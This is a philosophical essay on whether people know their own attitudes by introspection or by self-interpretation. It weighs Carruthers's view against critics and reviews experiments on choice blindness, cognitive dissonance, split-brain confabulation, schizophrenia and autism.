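In *Introspection and interpretation* (2009), the psychologists Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol argue that judgements vary in how much they rely on interpretation rather than relatively direct access. Turning one's inner speech into a judgement might take only trivial interpretation, whereas confabulating an explanation might take a great deal. They think studying this continuum would be more fruitful than arguing over whether a given judgement is introspective or interpretive.

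The monitor that uses Jim's behaviour shows what such a continuum could be. A strong signal alone makes the odds 9 to 1 that he wants tea. Pushing away his second mug was 20 times rarer when he wanted tea than when he was only imagining it, so a monitor that uses this behaviour fully will divide the odds by 20. A monitor could also give it less weight. If *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, the odds that Jim wants tea are

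9 × (1/20)^*w*.

When *w* is 0, the behaviour makes no difference and the probability that Jim wants tea is 0.9. The probability falls to 0.87 when *w* is 0.1, to 0.67 when *w* is 0.5, and to 0.31 when *w* is 1. If the monitor attributes a desire whenever the probability is above a half, it stops attributing this one when *w* reaches about 0.73. The process does not change in kind at that point, so it would be arbitrary to say that Jim introspects at 0.72 and interprets himself at 0.74.

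But the continuum has two ends. At one end, *w* is exactly 0 and nothing Jim has done can affect the result, which is the case Carruthers's definition counts as non-interpretive. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism lies here, although they allow that mindreading also produces some self-attributions. At the other end, the monitor has no signal from the desire and depends entirely on other evidence. Carruthers thinks all our knowledge of our own attitudes lies there. Whether people have any signal from their attitudes is a yes-or-no question, and the possibility of mixtures doesn't answer it.

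Carruthers can also object to Petty and Briñol's example of inner speech. On his view, a person needs collateral information to interpret even a silent sentence that they understand at once, like the one about the bank. The ease of an interpretation is a poor measure of how much the person relied on other evidence.

The idea of a continuum is more useful for predicting mistakes. If people give their own behaviour a small weight, misleading evidence about what they have done should change their self-attributions only when the inner signal is weak. If they have no inner signal, such evidence should matter much more, unless other private evidence, such as images and inner speech, outweighs it.

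### Seeing, imagining and theory

Peter Langland-Hassan and David Pereplyotchik, by contrast, think Carruthers allows too much introspection, because he exempts perceptions and images from interpretation.

Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that the system Carruthers describes for understanding other people could also produce all our judgements about ourselves. We would then need no separate, introspective access to any mental state. The difference between seeing or hearing something and imagining it is a good test of this argument, because the mindreading system may receive much the same content in both cases.

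Suppose a woman in the shower seems to hear her phone. She has been waiting for a call all morning, and when she turns off the water there is silence. She concludes that she imagined the ringing. She couldn't tell from the faint sound alone whether it was real, so she reached her conclusion by interpretation, relying on her expectations and circumstances.

Most cases are easier, such as when a phone rings beside her in a quiet room. It sounds loud and detailed, and she can't silence it by thinking about something else. Carruthers suggests that the mindreading system can recognise perceptions by properties of their content. A rule such as "if it is vivid and detailed, it is perceived" would use only the state in question, so it would be inferential without being interpretive, like the assumption that light comes from above. It would also mistake very vivid images for perceptions and very faint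 perceptions for images.

A rule based on control would be harder for Carruthers to accommodate. If the system counts the ringing as real because the woman can't stop it at will, it is comparing the sound with what she is trying to do. Her intention is another mental state, so by Carruthers's definition the system is interpreting her. He could still say that people use vividness in easy cases and other evidence in hard ones. This would keep the exception for perceptions but narrow it, and he would need evidence that vividness is usually enough.

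The same question arises for the woman in her chair, whose mindreading system has to register that she is only picturing a book. The system might detect a feature of the image itself, or it might infer this from the fact that she is facing a blank wall and can't be seeing a bookshelf. The second method is interpretive because it relies on her circumstances, but it doesn't lead to a regress. Her knowledge of the wall is knowledge of the world, so the system can use it without first attributing any other mental state to her.

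Pereplyotchik (2009), in *Global broadcasting and self-interpretation*, argues that all self-ascriptions are interpretive, including sensory ones. Carruthers infers from global broadcasting that we can know our sensory states without interpretation, but Pereplyotchik denies that this follows. Byrne's tomato example suggests why it might not, because getting from information about a tomato to "I see a tomato" may require a theory of what seeing is.

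This position derives from the philosophy of Wilfrid Sellars. According to *Self-Knowledge, Theoretical Knowledge and Science*, Sellars thought that our knowledge of our own minds is akin to theoretical knowledge in science, and that the difference between the theoretical and the non-theoretical is merely methodological, meaning that it concerns how we know about a thing, not what sort of thing it is. For example, astronomers first inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and later saw the same planet through a telescope.

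Sellars made the point about minds with a story about an imaginary community whose members talk about behaviour but have no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, proposes a theory that inner episodes, modelled on speech, cause what people say and do. At first his neighbours apply the theory to one another and to themselves on the same behavioural evidence. Later, with training, they learn to report their own thoughts reliably without observing their behaviour.

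The end of the story matters for Pereplyotchik's position because Jones's neighbours learned the concept of a thought from a theory, but no longer need the theory as a premise once they can report their thoughts directly. Similarly, someone who learned the word "migraine" from a medical book can still recognise her next migraine as soon as it begins. So even if all our mental concepts come from a theory, it doesn't follow that we infer our mental states whenever we apply those concepts. *Self-Knowledge, Theoretical Knowledge and Science* goes further and argues that Sellars's case for likening self-knowledge to theoretical knowledge fails.

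Carruthers and Pereplyotchik also use "interpretive" differently. Pereplyotchik calls a self-ascription interpretive if it results from an inference that applies folk psychology to oneself. Carruthers also requires the inference to use collateral information. Suppose someone judges that she is perceiving something by applying the generalisation that vivid, detailed experiences are perceptions, and uses no information except the experience itself. Carruthers would not call her judgement interpretive, but Pereplyotchik would if the generalisation belongs to folk psychology. Part of their dispute is therefore about the word, though they may also disagree about whether people use any such generalisation.

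### Rey's modest alternative

Georges Rey argues that the mind introspects by reading tags on its own attitudes. His defence of introspection is modest because it allows that people interpret themselves whenever tags are missing or don't help.

Tags are attractive because the same image and the same words can accompany very different attitudes. Someone who pictures her brother at the door might be hoping that he will come, expecting him or dreading his visit. She can usually say which, even if she is sitting still and nothing in the room gives her a clue. A tag would easily explain how she can do this. Carruthers would appeal to other sensory evidence, such as a flutter of excitement or a sinking feeling, together with what she remembers about her brother. This explains how she tells hope from dread. It less obviously explains how she tells a calm expectation from an idle supposition, since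 these may not feel like anything in particular.

Carruthers's appeal to simplicity is weakest here, because it counts only if a single mechanism can explain all the cases, which Rey doubts. But Rey needs cases in which people are accurate about their attitudes and better evidence would not explain their accuracy. A case in which sensory evidence seems insufficient is not enough, because people may use evidence without noticing it.

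Tags and interpretation could also work together. The woman's judgement might draw on an unreliable tag, a sinking feeling and her memories of the last visit. It would then be at least partly peculiar, as Silins requires, and interpretive on the literal reading of Carruthers's definition. Rey would still be right on the point that matters to him, the existence of tags, because Carruthers says that there are none for the mindreading system to read.

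### Three criteria and six cases

The table applies three criteria separately. The strictest allows no inference of any kind. The second allows inference but no collateral information, which is half of Carruthers's definition. The third is partial peculiarity. "Yes" means the case satisfies the criterion.

| Case | No inference | No collateral information | At least partly peculiar |
|---|---|---|---|
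| A monitor with a fixed rule detects a desire for tea | No | Yes | Yes |
| "*p*, so I believe that *p*" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hearing one's inner speech and concluding what one has decided | No | No | Yes |
| Imagining that no birthday call comes and concluding that one hopes for one | No | No | Yes |
| Judging oneself full only from an empty plate | No | No | No |
| Reading one's own brain scan | No | Yes, if the scan shows the state itself | No |

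The verdict on "*p*, so I believe that *p*" depends on how inference is defined. Peters defines it more narrowly, so he would say that this case meets the first criterion. The verdict on inner speech would also change if a silent sentence could itself be a decision.

None of the six cases satisfies the strictest criterion, so that criterion can't help us choose between theories on which a computation produces self-knowledge. It is useful mainly to those who think we are directly acquainted with states such as pain.

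The brain scan shows why avoiding collateral information isn't enough for introspection. If a display shows the neural activity that constitutes Jim's desire for tea, he can learn of the desire from it without considering his behaviour, his surroundings or his other mental states. (He does have to know that it is his scan, which is arguably a fact about his circumstances.) Pam could read the same display in the same way, so Carruthers can exclude the scan only with his other condition, that introspection must differ in kind from the way we learn about other people's minds.

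Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, exclude the scan for a different reason. They ask how any mind, including an animal's or a machine's, could represent its own states. By their deliberately liberal starting definition, a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing at the time. The definition doesn't require the process to be peculiar or free of inference, so it includes the self-interpretation Carruthers describes, and it would include judging oneself full from an empty plate. It excludes scientists who study their own brain images, because with present technology the results don't usually arrive in a form that could guide behaviour as it happens. If Jim wore glasses that displayed his desires the moment they arose, he might well be introspecting by this definition,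 but not by Silins's if other people could use the display too.

Kammerer and Frankish imagine adding a device for introspection to a simple mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but can't represent them. An engineer would have to choose how directly the device depends on the states it represents. A mercury thermometer, for example, represents temperature directly, while a weather app relies on a long series of steps. The engineer would also have to choose whether the output should be more like a belief, built from concepts, or more like a sensation, and how much the rest of the mind could alter the way the device works. Kammerer and Frankish treat all three choices as matters of degree.

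These choices are largely independent of whether the device interprets. Jim's monitor could receive its signal through twenty intermediate steps and use no collateral information, or receive it straight from the desire and combine it with what he has just done. Either way, its output could be the belief that he wants tea or only a feeling that draws him to the kettle. A device that interprets him could also follow a formula he can't change, much as he can't change how his visual system represents size. So even if we knew that people form judgements about themselves automatically and can't control how they do it, we would not know whether they were interpreting themselves.

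If two people describe every step of a process in the same way and differ only over whether to call it introspection, their disagreement is verbal. Silins and Carruthers could be disagreeing in this way about the birthday call. Silins recognises that Carruthers is concerned with access that is both peculiar and non-interpretive, which is narrower than introspection in Silins's sense, so it would be a mistake to cite the birthday call as a counterexample to Carruthers's theory. Once everyone agrees that seeing the poker affected what the person thought she felt, the dispute over whether a judgement can be both perceptual and introspective is also largely verbal.

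Some disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "introspection". Rey, Nichols and Stich think that information about some of our attitudes reaches our judgements about ourselves without first taking sensory form, and Carruthers thinks it never does. Langland-Hassan and Carruthers disagree about what the mind needs to attribute perceptions and images to itself. Those who agree that a judgement has both inner and outer sources may still disagree about which has more influence. An experiment could test this. If someone believes her answer depends on how full she feels, but it depends only on what is on her plate, then changing what is on the plate should change her answer and changing how full she feels should not.

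## Experiments that mislead people about their own minds

If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour and circumstances, an experimenter should be able to change what they report by changing the behaviour or circumstances without changing the attitude. A mistaken report alone doesn't show that the person inferred it, because, as Silins notes in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, someone who reaches a false conclusion about herself may have reached it by introspection. Carruthers needs people to err consistently in the direction of the planted evidence, as an onlooker with the same evidence would.

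An experiment of this kind is hard to design. The attitude has to stay the same, and a treatment strong enough to mislead someone about her attitude may well change it. The question also has to be about the attitude rather than its cause. A mechanism that detects Jim's desire for tea need not detect that the smell of a colleague's cup caused it. Finally, the subject has to answer promptly. If someone asks Jim next week whether he wanted tea this afternoon, he may fill gaps in his memory by considering what he usually wants in the afternoon, even if he introspected the desire perfectly at the time.

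### Stockings and faces

The most famous experiment in this literature is about whether people know what caused their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the experimenters asked whether a pair's position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

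Silins points out that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper contains no examples of the reasons shoppers gave for their choice of stockings, and no claim that they believed the stockings differed. The usual retelling, in which shoppers said the pair they chose was silkier or smoother, adds details that are not in the paper. As far as one can tell from it, they may have said that they picked at random. Nisbett and Wilson also doubted that position itself was responsible for the choices, and suggested that people may favour whatever they looked at last.

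Even the embellished version would not help Carruthers much. The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about why, and a defender of introspection can say that it doesn't reveal why we make our choices. Silins thinks it sometimes does, and cites experiments by Reyes and Sackur in which people seemed able to tell how they had guided their attention while searching a display. But a person could have that ability and still not notice that a stocking's place in a row had affected their choice.

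Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues reported a more striking effect, choice blindness, in *Science* in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph. People noticed the swap at the time on about 13 per cent of the rigged trials, and counting those who later claimed to have suspected something raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. The rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. For example, one man who had chosen a woman without earrings said that he liked earrings.

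He can't have been reporting the reason for his choice, so he must have constructed the explanation from the photograph in his hand. But the question was about the cause of a past choice, so it has both of the defects described above. He may have detected his preference while he was choosing and then forgotten which of the two unfamiliar faces he preferred.

The same group later tested attitudes. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after people had marked their answers. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. This result is harder for defenders of introspection to dismiss, because someone who can detect what she believes about, say, government surveillance could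 check the sheet against her belief. She might not bother, though, since people rarely expect their answers to change on the page. She might also have had no firm opinion and formed one while reading. The researchers have also found that people who are handed a face they rejected are more likely to choose it when they see the pair again, so the trick seems to change preferences as well as reports of them.

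### Essays against one's own view

Carruthers also cites research in which people argue for something they oppose. In one experiment, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones (1967) asked Duke University students to write in favour of a law that banned certain speakers from state campuses, and paid them either 50 cents or $2.50. They told some of the students beforehand that they were free to refuse. In this group, students paid 50 cents afterwards rated the law at about 3.0 on a seven-point scale, while those paid $2.50 rated it at about 1.6. Among students who weren't told they could refuse, the better-paid were more favourable, at about 2.3 against 1.7.

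Two well-known theories offer explanations of why low pay should have this effect. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, students who argue against their own opinion feel an unpleasant conflict. A large fee justifies what they did, but students who wrote for 50 cents lack that justification and relieve the conflict by changing their opinion. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, the students reason as an onlooker would, and conclude that anyone who freely defends the law for 50 cents can't be strongly against it.

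Only Bem's explanation supports Carruthers. If Festinger is right, the students came to dislike the law less and reported their new attitude correctly.

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They modelled the study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each condition and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

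The 4,898 recruits were university students, and in most laboratories the topic was a substantial increase in tuition fees. Researchers told some students to write arguments for the increase. They gave others the same instruction but added that taking part was completely voluntary, and had them sign a form acknowledging this. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that the university should raise its fees. Most had answered the same question at least a week earlier.

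The reminder made students feel much freer to decline (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale), but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. Students who wrote freely in favour of higher fees gave an average rating of 2.60, and those who were instructed to do so gave 2.66. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely. Excluding students who hadn't followed the instructions didn't change the result, and results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

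Students who had proposed other policies gave an average rating of 2.14, which was 0.26 standard deviations below the students who wrote freely for the increase. Spending five minutes defending higher fees therefore moved people by about half a point on average, but left them firmly opposed.

The missing effect of choice is a problem for self-interpretation as well as for dissonance. Jones and Victor Harris found in 1967 that readers attributed the view in an essay to its author even when they knew that somebody had assigned it, but did so more strongly when they thought the author had chosen it. If the students had judged themselves in the same way, those who felt free to refuse should have reported more favourable attitudes. Carruthers could reasonably reply that an essay written at a researcher's request is weak evidence of anyone's opinion, but then the essay experiments can't be good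 evidence for his theory either.

Vaidis and colleagues consider several explanations for the remaining effect. They argue against self-perception because both groups who defended the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the group who didn't, and self-perception theory doesn't involve such feelings. This isn't decisive, since a person could feel uncomfortable and also draw conclusions from what she has written. Discomfort doesn't explain the change in attitude, because among the students who wrote freely for the increase, those who felt worse were *less* favourable to it afterwards.

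A simpler explanation, which the experiments can't rule out, is that the students persuaded themselves. Someone who has spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them quite good. Her opinion would then have changed a little, and her rating would be accurate. The wording of the question also fits this explanation. The students were asked whether the university should raise its fees, so a student could answer by thinking about fees, without attributing a belief to herself. Her belief about fees could directly make her circle a 3, as Carruthers thinks Jim's belief makes him say "1066".

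The multi-laboratory study varied only choice, so it doesn't show whether the experiments on pay would replicate. But the older literature as a whole is a poor basis for confidence. In *When replication fails*, a response to commentaries, Sleegers et al. (2024) surveyed research on dissonance and found that underpowered studies were pervasive. They concluded that there are substantial concerns about the essay method's reliability.

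### Nodding at weak arguments

In 2003, Briñol and Petty, who proposed the continuum between introspection and interpretation, tried to influence students' opinions by having them move their heads. They told the students that the experiment was a test of how well headphones worked during movement. Some students nodded and others shook their heads while they listened to a message in favour of requiring students to carry identity cards. Half of each group heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones.

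According to Macmillan's *Nod If You Agree*, a textbook summary of the data, students who nodded agreed more with the strong message than with the weak one, while the strength of the arguments did not affect students who shook their heads. With weak arguments, nodding made people less favourable to the cards. If people simply took their own nodding as a sign of agreement, nodding should have made both messages more persuasive.

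Briñol and Petty's explanation, set out in In-Mind's *Embodied Persuasion*, is that nodding makes people more confident in whatever they are thinking, just as another person's nods make us more confident in what we are saying. A student who hears a feeble argument thinks "that's a terrible reason", and nodding makes her surer of it. Her thoughts could be scored +1 if they favour the cards and −1 if they don't, with her attitude equal to that score multiplied by her confidence. If nodding raises her confidence from 0.2 to 0.8, her attitude moves from 0.2 to 0.8 when the arguments are strong, but from −0.2 to −0.8 when they are weak. If nodding simply increased agreement, her attitude would rise in both cases.

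The crossed design makes this a much better experiment than one in which people only nod or shake their heads at a single message. The result also fits Carruthers's theory, with some adjustment. He can say that the mindreading system treats the nod as assent to the student's silent comment and therefore attributes a firmer opinion to her. But the result is equally compatible with nodding having made her opinion firmer. On that reading, she ends up thinking worse of identity cards and says so when the experimenters ask. To show that she had misjudged her own attitude, they would need some other measure of it, such as whether she later signed a petition against the cards.

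### Decisions that somebody else made

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley avoided this difficulty in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) by asking people directly about their intentions immediately after an event that someone else had caused. Two people, one of them working for the experimenters, placed their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty small objects, stopping about every half minute. Both wore headphones, through which the real participant heard occasional words and music that signalled when to stop.

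On some trials the experimenters told the confederate to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. She then rated the stop from 0 (she had let it happen) to 100 (she had intended it).

The average rating was around 60 when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and around 45 when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. The confederate did the same thing each time, so the only difference was whether the participant had been thinking of a swan shortly beforehand. An onlooker who knew her thoughts would also treat that one as evidence that she meant to stop there, since people who intend to stop at something have usually just thought of it.

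Hearing the word might have made the participant want to stop at the swan. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this on trials where the confederate didn't force the stop, and found that the cursor came to rest no nearer to an object when the participant had just heard its name. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't exclude an inclination too weak to move the mouse.

This is the best evidence in the group for Carruthers, because the participants were answering a question about a current or very recent intention, and their recent mental life influenced the answer. But the effect is modest. A well-timed word raised the average rating by about 15 points on a 100-point scale, and people gave themselves almost half the credit even without one. They did, after all, have a hand on the board and had been trying to stop the cursor somewhere at about that time. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) used a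 similar task with a computer in place of the confederate, and reported that people felt more responsible for stopping a moving square in a certain position if that position had flashed up briefly beforehand.

Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) used magnetic pulses to bias people's choices. They asked people to wait for a click, then choose whether to extend the left or the right index finger. The click came from a magnetic coil as it delivered a pulse to the motor area on one side of the brain, to an area further forward, or away from the head. A pulse over the motor area made people more likely to move the finger on the opposite side of the body, mainly when they responded within 200 milliseconds. The pulse had no effect on slower responses or when the coil was in either of the other positions. People didn't notice the bias and felt that they were choosing as usual.

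Carruthers takes this as a case in which people believe they made a decision that they never made. That would follow if the pulse caused the movement by itself. But a pulse that directly makes a finger twitch does so within a few hundredths of a second, and these responses seem to have been ordinary movements that the pulse made more likely. The pulse may have influenced the person's choice between two options while she was making it. If so, she did decide to move her left finger and was right to say so. She was unaware only of one cause of her decision, much as the shoppers were unaware of an influence on their choice of stockings, and no theory of introspection implies that people can detect a magnetic pulse.

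### The refilling soup bowl

Wansink, Painter and North (2005), in *Bottomless Bowls*, misled people about how much they had eaten. They invited 54 people to a lunch of tomato soup, in groups of four. Two of the bowls on each table slowly refilled from a pot through a hidden tube in the bottom. After twenty minutes, people with these bowls had eaten 14.7 ounces on average, 73 per cent more than the 8.5 ounces eaten by people with normal bowls. Yet the two groups estimated that they had eaten a similar number of calories (127 and 123), and they did not differ significantly in how full they said they were (an average of 5.1 and 5.7 on a nine-point scale).

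Silins argues that people with refilling bowls must have felt fuller than the others, since they had eaten much more. If they had judged their fullness by how they felt, their ratings should have been clearly higher. He concludes that they judged it by the bowl, as anyone at the table could have done, while probably believing that they were going by how their stomachs felt.

That argument relies on the two groups giving the same ratings, but with roughly 27 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish this. If ratings of fullness varied about as much as answers to the other nine-point questions, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a difference of 0.6 runs from about −0.7 to 1.9. A difference of nearly two points would be easy to feel, so failing to find a significant difference is only weak evidence that the groups did not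 differ.

The bowls also differed visibly. To keep anyone from running out, a server topped up the normal bowls once they were down to a quarter, so those diners could tell that they might have eaten more than a bowlful. Of the eleven people who estimated that they had eaten more than 16 ounces, only two had a refilling bowl.

Wansink's work in general raises graver doubts. Critics found serious problems in many of his papers, and in 2018 his employer, Cornell University, concluded that he had committed academic misconduct. *Did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raised the possibility that this experiment never took place. The post also mentions evidence that the experiment did take place. The paper contains three paragraphs on how the apparatus worked, and Wansink described in a book how the bowls failed at the first practice session.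 Silins notes that the most meticulous critics of Wansink's research didn't directly challenge the soup study. He also cites similar experiments by Barbara Rolls, in which changing the size of a sandwich didn't change how hungry people said they were.

*Visual cues and food intake* (Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered replication in which people with refilling bowls again ate more, though the difference was smaller. FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the difference as 32 per cent, or 0.45 standard deviations, whereas the averages in the original paper imply about 0.84 standard deviations. The effect on eating therefore appears to be real, but the amount of soup someone eats isn't a report about her mind.

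The smaller effect also weakens Silins's answer to the objection that seeing a bowl still half full may have made people *feel* less full, in which case their ratings were accurate. Silins thinks this unlikely because the effect would have to be so large. By comparison, when people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, their knowledge that bananas are yellow makes them overcorrect only slightly towards blue. But if people ate only a third more soup, the sight of the bowl would have had less extra fullness to offset. It is also unclear how to compare the two effects, because eating 73 per cent more soup doesn't make a person feel 73 per cent fuller.

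The soup experiment is odd support for Carruthers, since he accepts that people introspect their bodily sensations. If participants really judged how full they felt by looking at the bowl, they were interpreting themselves in a case where his theory says they don't need to. That result would better fit Pereplyotchik's view that all such judgements are interpretive, or the view that people can introspect their sensations but often don't bother to.

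Silins mentions another experiment that may have changed the state itself. Dutton and Aron (1974) found that men who had just crossed a frightening bridge seemed more attracted to a woman who interviewed them there, supposedly because they mistook their excitement for attraction. But danger may really make people more easily attracted to those they meet. If so, the men were right that they felt attracted, and may have been wrong only about why.

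### Falling back on interpretation

Goldman's more general answer to experiments like these is that people introspect many of their attitudes, but turn their ordinary capacity for mindreading on themselves when introspection can't supply an answer. Someone who has to explain a choice she can't remember, or say whether she meant to stop a cursor that two people were pushing, guesses from the available evidence. Her guess may be wrong, but that doesn't show that she has to guess whether she has decided to get up from her chair. Nichols, Stich and Rey also accept that people sometimes interpret themselves in this way.

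Carruthers replies that an introspective mechanism should have prevented at least some of these mistakes. If the participant had a way of detecting her decisions, it would have detected none when the confederate stopped the cursor. She should then have realised that she hadn't decided anything, and that knowledge should have overridden the guess. Her claiming some credit anyway suggests that she had no such mechanism.

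How good this reply is depends on how often the mechanism would miss a decision. Suppose that the participant's other evidence, such as her thought of a swan and her hand on the board, makes the odds 4 to 1 that she decided to stop. Suppose also that a monitor registers a fraction *h* of her decisions and never registers one that she didn't make. If it registers nothing, the odds that she decided fall to

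4 × (1 − *h*).

If the monitor catches 95 per cent of her decisions and detects none this time, the odds that she decided fall to 1 to 5, and she should confidently deny having decided. If it catches only half, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and she should still think she probably did. A failure to detect a decision should change her answer only if the monitor catches more than three quarters of her decisions.

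Carruthers's reply is therefore strong against Armstrong, whose scanner works almost continuously. It is weaker against Goldman, on whose account introspection begins when a person attends to her own state. The participant was attending to the music, the picture and her partner, and only afterwards did anyone ask what she had intended. By then there might have been nothing left for introspection to find. (Carruthers presses the same argument with split-brain patients, who explain actions that their speaking hemisphere did not initiate.)

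He also argues that people can't tell from the inside whether they are interpreting themselves or supposedly introspecting. Fiala and Nichols disagree, arguing that people who confabulate typically do so with little confidence. But when Johansson and Hall compared explanations of real choices with explanations of switched ones, the two sets were about equally certain, specific and emotional. Both sets concerned reasons for a choice, though, so people may have been interpreting themselves in both.

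This defence makes Goldman's theory as hard to refute as Nichols and Stich's, unless he can say in advance when introspection will not be operating. He could do this by appealing to attention. If Wegner and Wheatley's participants had been watching for their own decisions from the start, Goldman should expect the well-timed word to lose most of its influence. Carruthers could also expect it to lose some influence, because people who watch for their decisions will also notice more of their images and inner speech. Goldman's and Carruthers's predictions would clearly differ only if participants noticed no images or words from which they could infer what they had decided.

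## Evidence from patients and from sampled reports of thought

Misleading people about themselves can reveal what information they use, but not whether they judge their own minds by the same mechanism as other people's. Patients may provide better evidence on that. If two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, illness or injury should sometimes remove one and spare the other. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, or a double dissociation if each ability can be lost without the other.

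If people have one mechanism for knowing their own minds and another for knowing other people's, a patient should be able to lose either ability and keep the other. Both dissociations are also possible if a single mechanism does both jobs but receives information about the person's own mind by a private route. A patient with damage to that route could understand her friends but not herself, while damage to whatever interprets behaviour would have the opposite effect. If understanding others depends on self-knowledge, a patient could stop understanding others, perhaps because she could no longer imagine their situations, and still know her own mind, but she could not lose self-knowledge alone. Carruthers's mindreading-first model allows neither dissociation for attitudes, except through differences in evidence. For example, someone without inner speech or mental images would have less evidence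 about her own attitudes.

### The man who went for a Coke

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a word shown to the left of where a patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which can follow simple instructions but normally can't speak. In a case that Carruthers discusses, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed the word "Walk!" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the man got up and started to leave the testing van. When someone asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke from the house. The answer came from his left hemisphere, which had no information about the word.

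He had evidently worked out a sensible reason for what he was doing, but he didn't offer it as a guess. Gazzaniga, whom Roche quotes, says these patients understand their surgery at least partly, yet never explain an odd choice by saying that the information went to the other hemisphere. The experimenters sometimes reminded a patient called Joe that his left hand might point at things because of the operation. Joe agreed, but went back to inventing reasons in the next series of trials.

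Roche argues that self-interpretation probably feels the same to other people as it does to split-brain patients, because cutting the connection between the hemispheres is unlikely to change how it feels in the left one. This seems right. We know how it felt to the patients only from what they said and didn't say, but their behaviour is good evidence that a person can interpret herself while believing that she is just reporting what is on her mind.

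The case doesn't show that people with intact brains always interpret themselves. The left hemisphere had made no decision to leave, so even a perfect monitor there would have found nothing. Carruthers thinks the patient should then have said he didn't know. But as with the cursor, whether he should have said so depends on his other evidence, and people hardly ever walk out of a room without deciding to. Joe's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the reminder gave him a reason to distrust that evidence. But it is equally hard for Carruthers to explain, since a system that interprets people by their circumstances should also have used the reminder.

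### Inserted thoughts

Nichols and Stich argue that schizophrenia provides one half of a double dissociation. Some people with schizophrenia have passivity experiences, in which they feel that someone else is moving their limbs, putting thoughts into their minds or taking thoughts out. In research by Chris Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran, patients with these symptoms understood stories about other people's beliefs roughly as well as healthy people did. Nichols and Stich conclude that these patients have a faulty monitoring mechanism and intact mindreading.

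The symptoms don't fit that explanation very well. A woman who complains that a stranger has put a thought into her head has noticed the thought and can usually say what it is. If her monitor had failed to copy it, she would be unaware of it. If the monitor had used the wrong schema, she might mistake a hope for a belief. Neither fault explains why she thinks the thought belongs to somebody else.

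Carruthers prefers an explanation based on action. When someone moves her arm, her brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict how the movement will feel, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. If the comparison between prediction and sensation goes wrong, her own movement can feel like something happening to her. If inner speech is a kind of imagined speaking, it may go wrong in the same way. The patient would then be mistaken about who produced a movement or a silent sentence, but would not have lost any ability to detect her beliefs and desires.

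Between 60 and 80 per cent of people with schizophrenia hear voices, according to Langland-Hassan (2016), and philosophers dispute whether faulty self-monitoring of this sort explains them. Langland-Hassan distinguishes accounts on which the brain fails to dampen the sensory effects of its own actions from less familiar accounts that connect voices and inserted thoughts with patients' disorganised speech. Wu, in *Explaining Schizophrenia*, rejects self-monitoring accounts of voices and argues that the experience of hearing them arises automatically and persists. Carruthers doesn't need to settle this dispute, because passivity experiences are poor evidence about a mechanism for detecting attitudes if they come from any disorder of acting, speaking or hearing.

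### Measuring both abilities in autism

The other half of Nichols and Stich's case concerns autism. Autism often makes it hard to understand other people, but they argue that autistic people can still know their own minds. Farrant, Boucher and Blades (1999), for instance, tested what autistic children understood about their own memory and found no impairment. Frith and Happé (1999), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness*, suggested instead that people who persistently fail tests about others' false beliefs may, in extreme cases, be unable to reflect on their own intentions. Carruthers can explain many reports of good self-knowledge in autism by pointing out that autistic people often learn a good deal about minds and can apply it to themselves.

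Measuring both abilities in the same people is more informative. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-authored, did this with 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants chose the lighter or more densely dotted of two patches, then answered yes or no to "Are you confident?". In a second version, they clicked on a triangle or a circle instead of answering. A triangle or a "yes" won 30 points after a correct choice and lost 30 after a mistake, while a circle or a "no" won or lost 10.

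The researchers measured how well each child told the patches apart (*d*′). They also calculated meta-*d*′, which measures on the same scale how well the child's second response separated correct choices from mistakes. A ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ of 1 means that the child used all the information behind the choices when judging confidence. When children answered the question, the ratio averaged 0.51 in the autistic group and 1.45 in the other group. When they clicked on shapes, the averages were 1.04 and 0.60, which did not differ significantly. The autistic children were also worse at describing films in which triangles seemed to deceive each other (46 per cent against 70).

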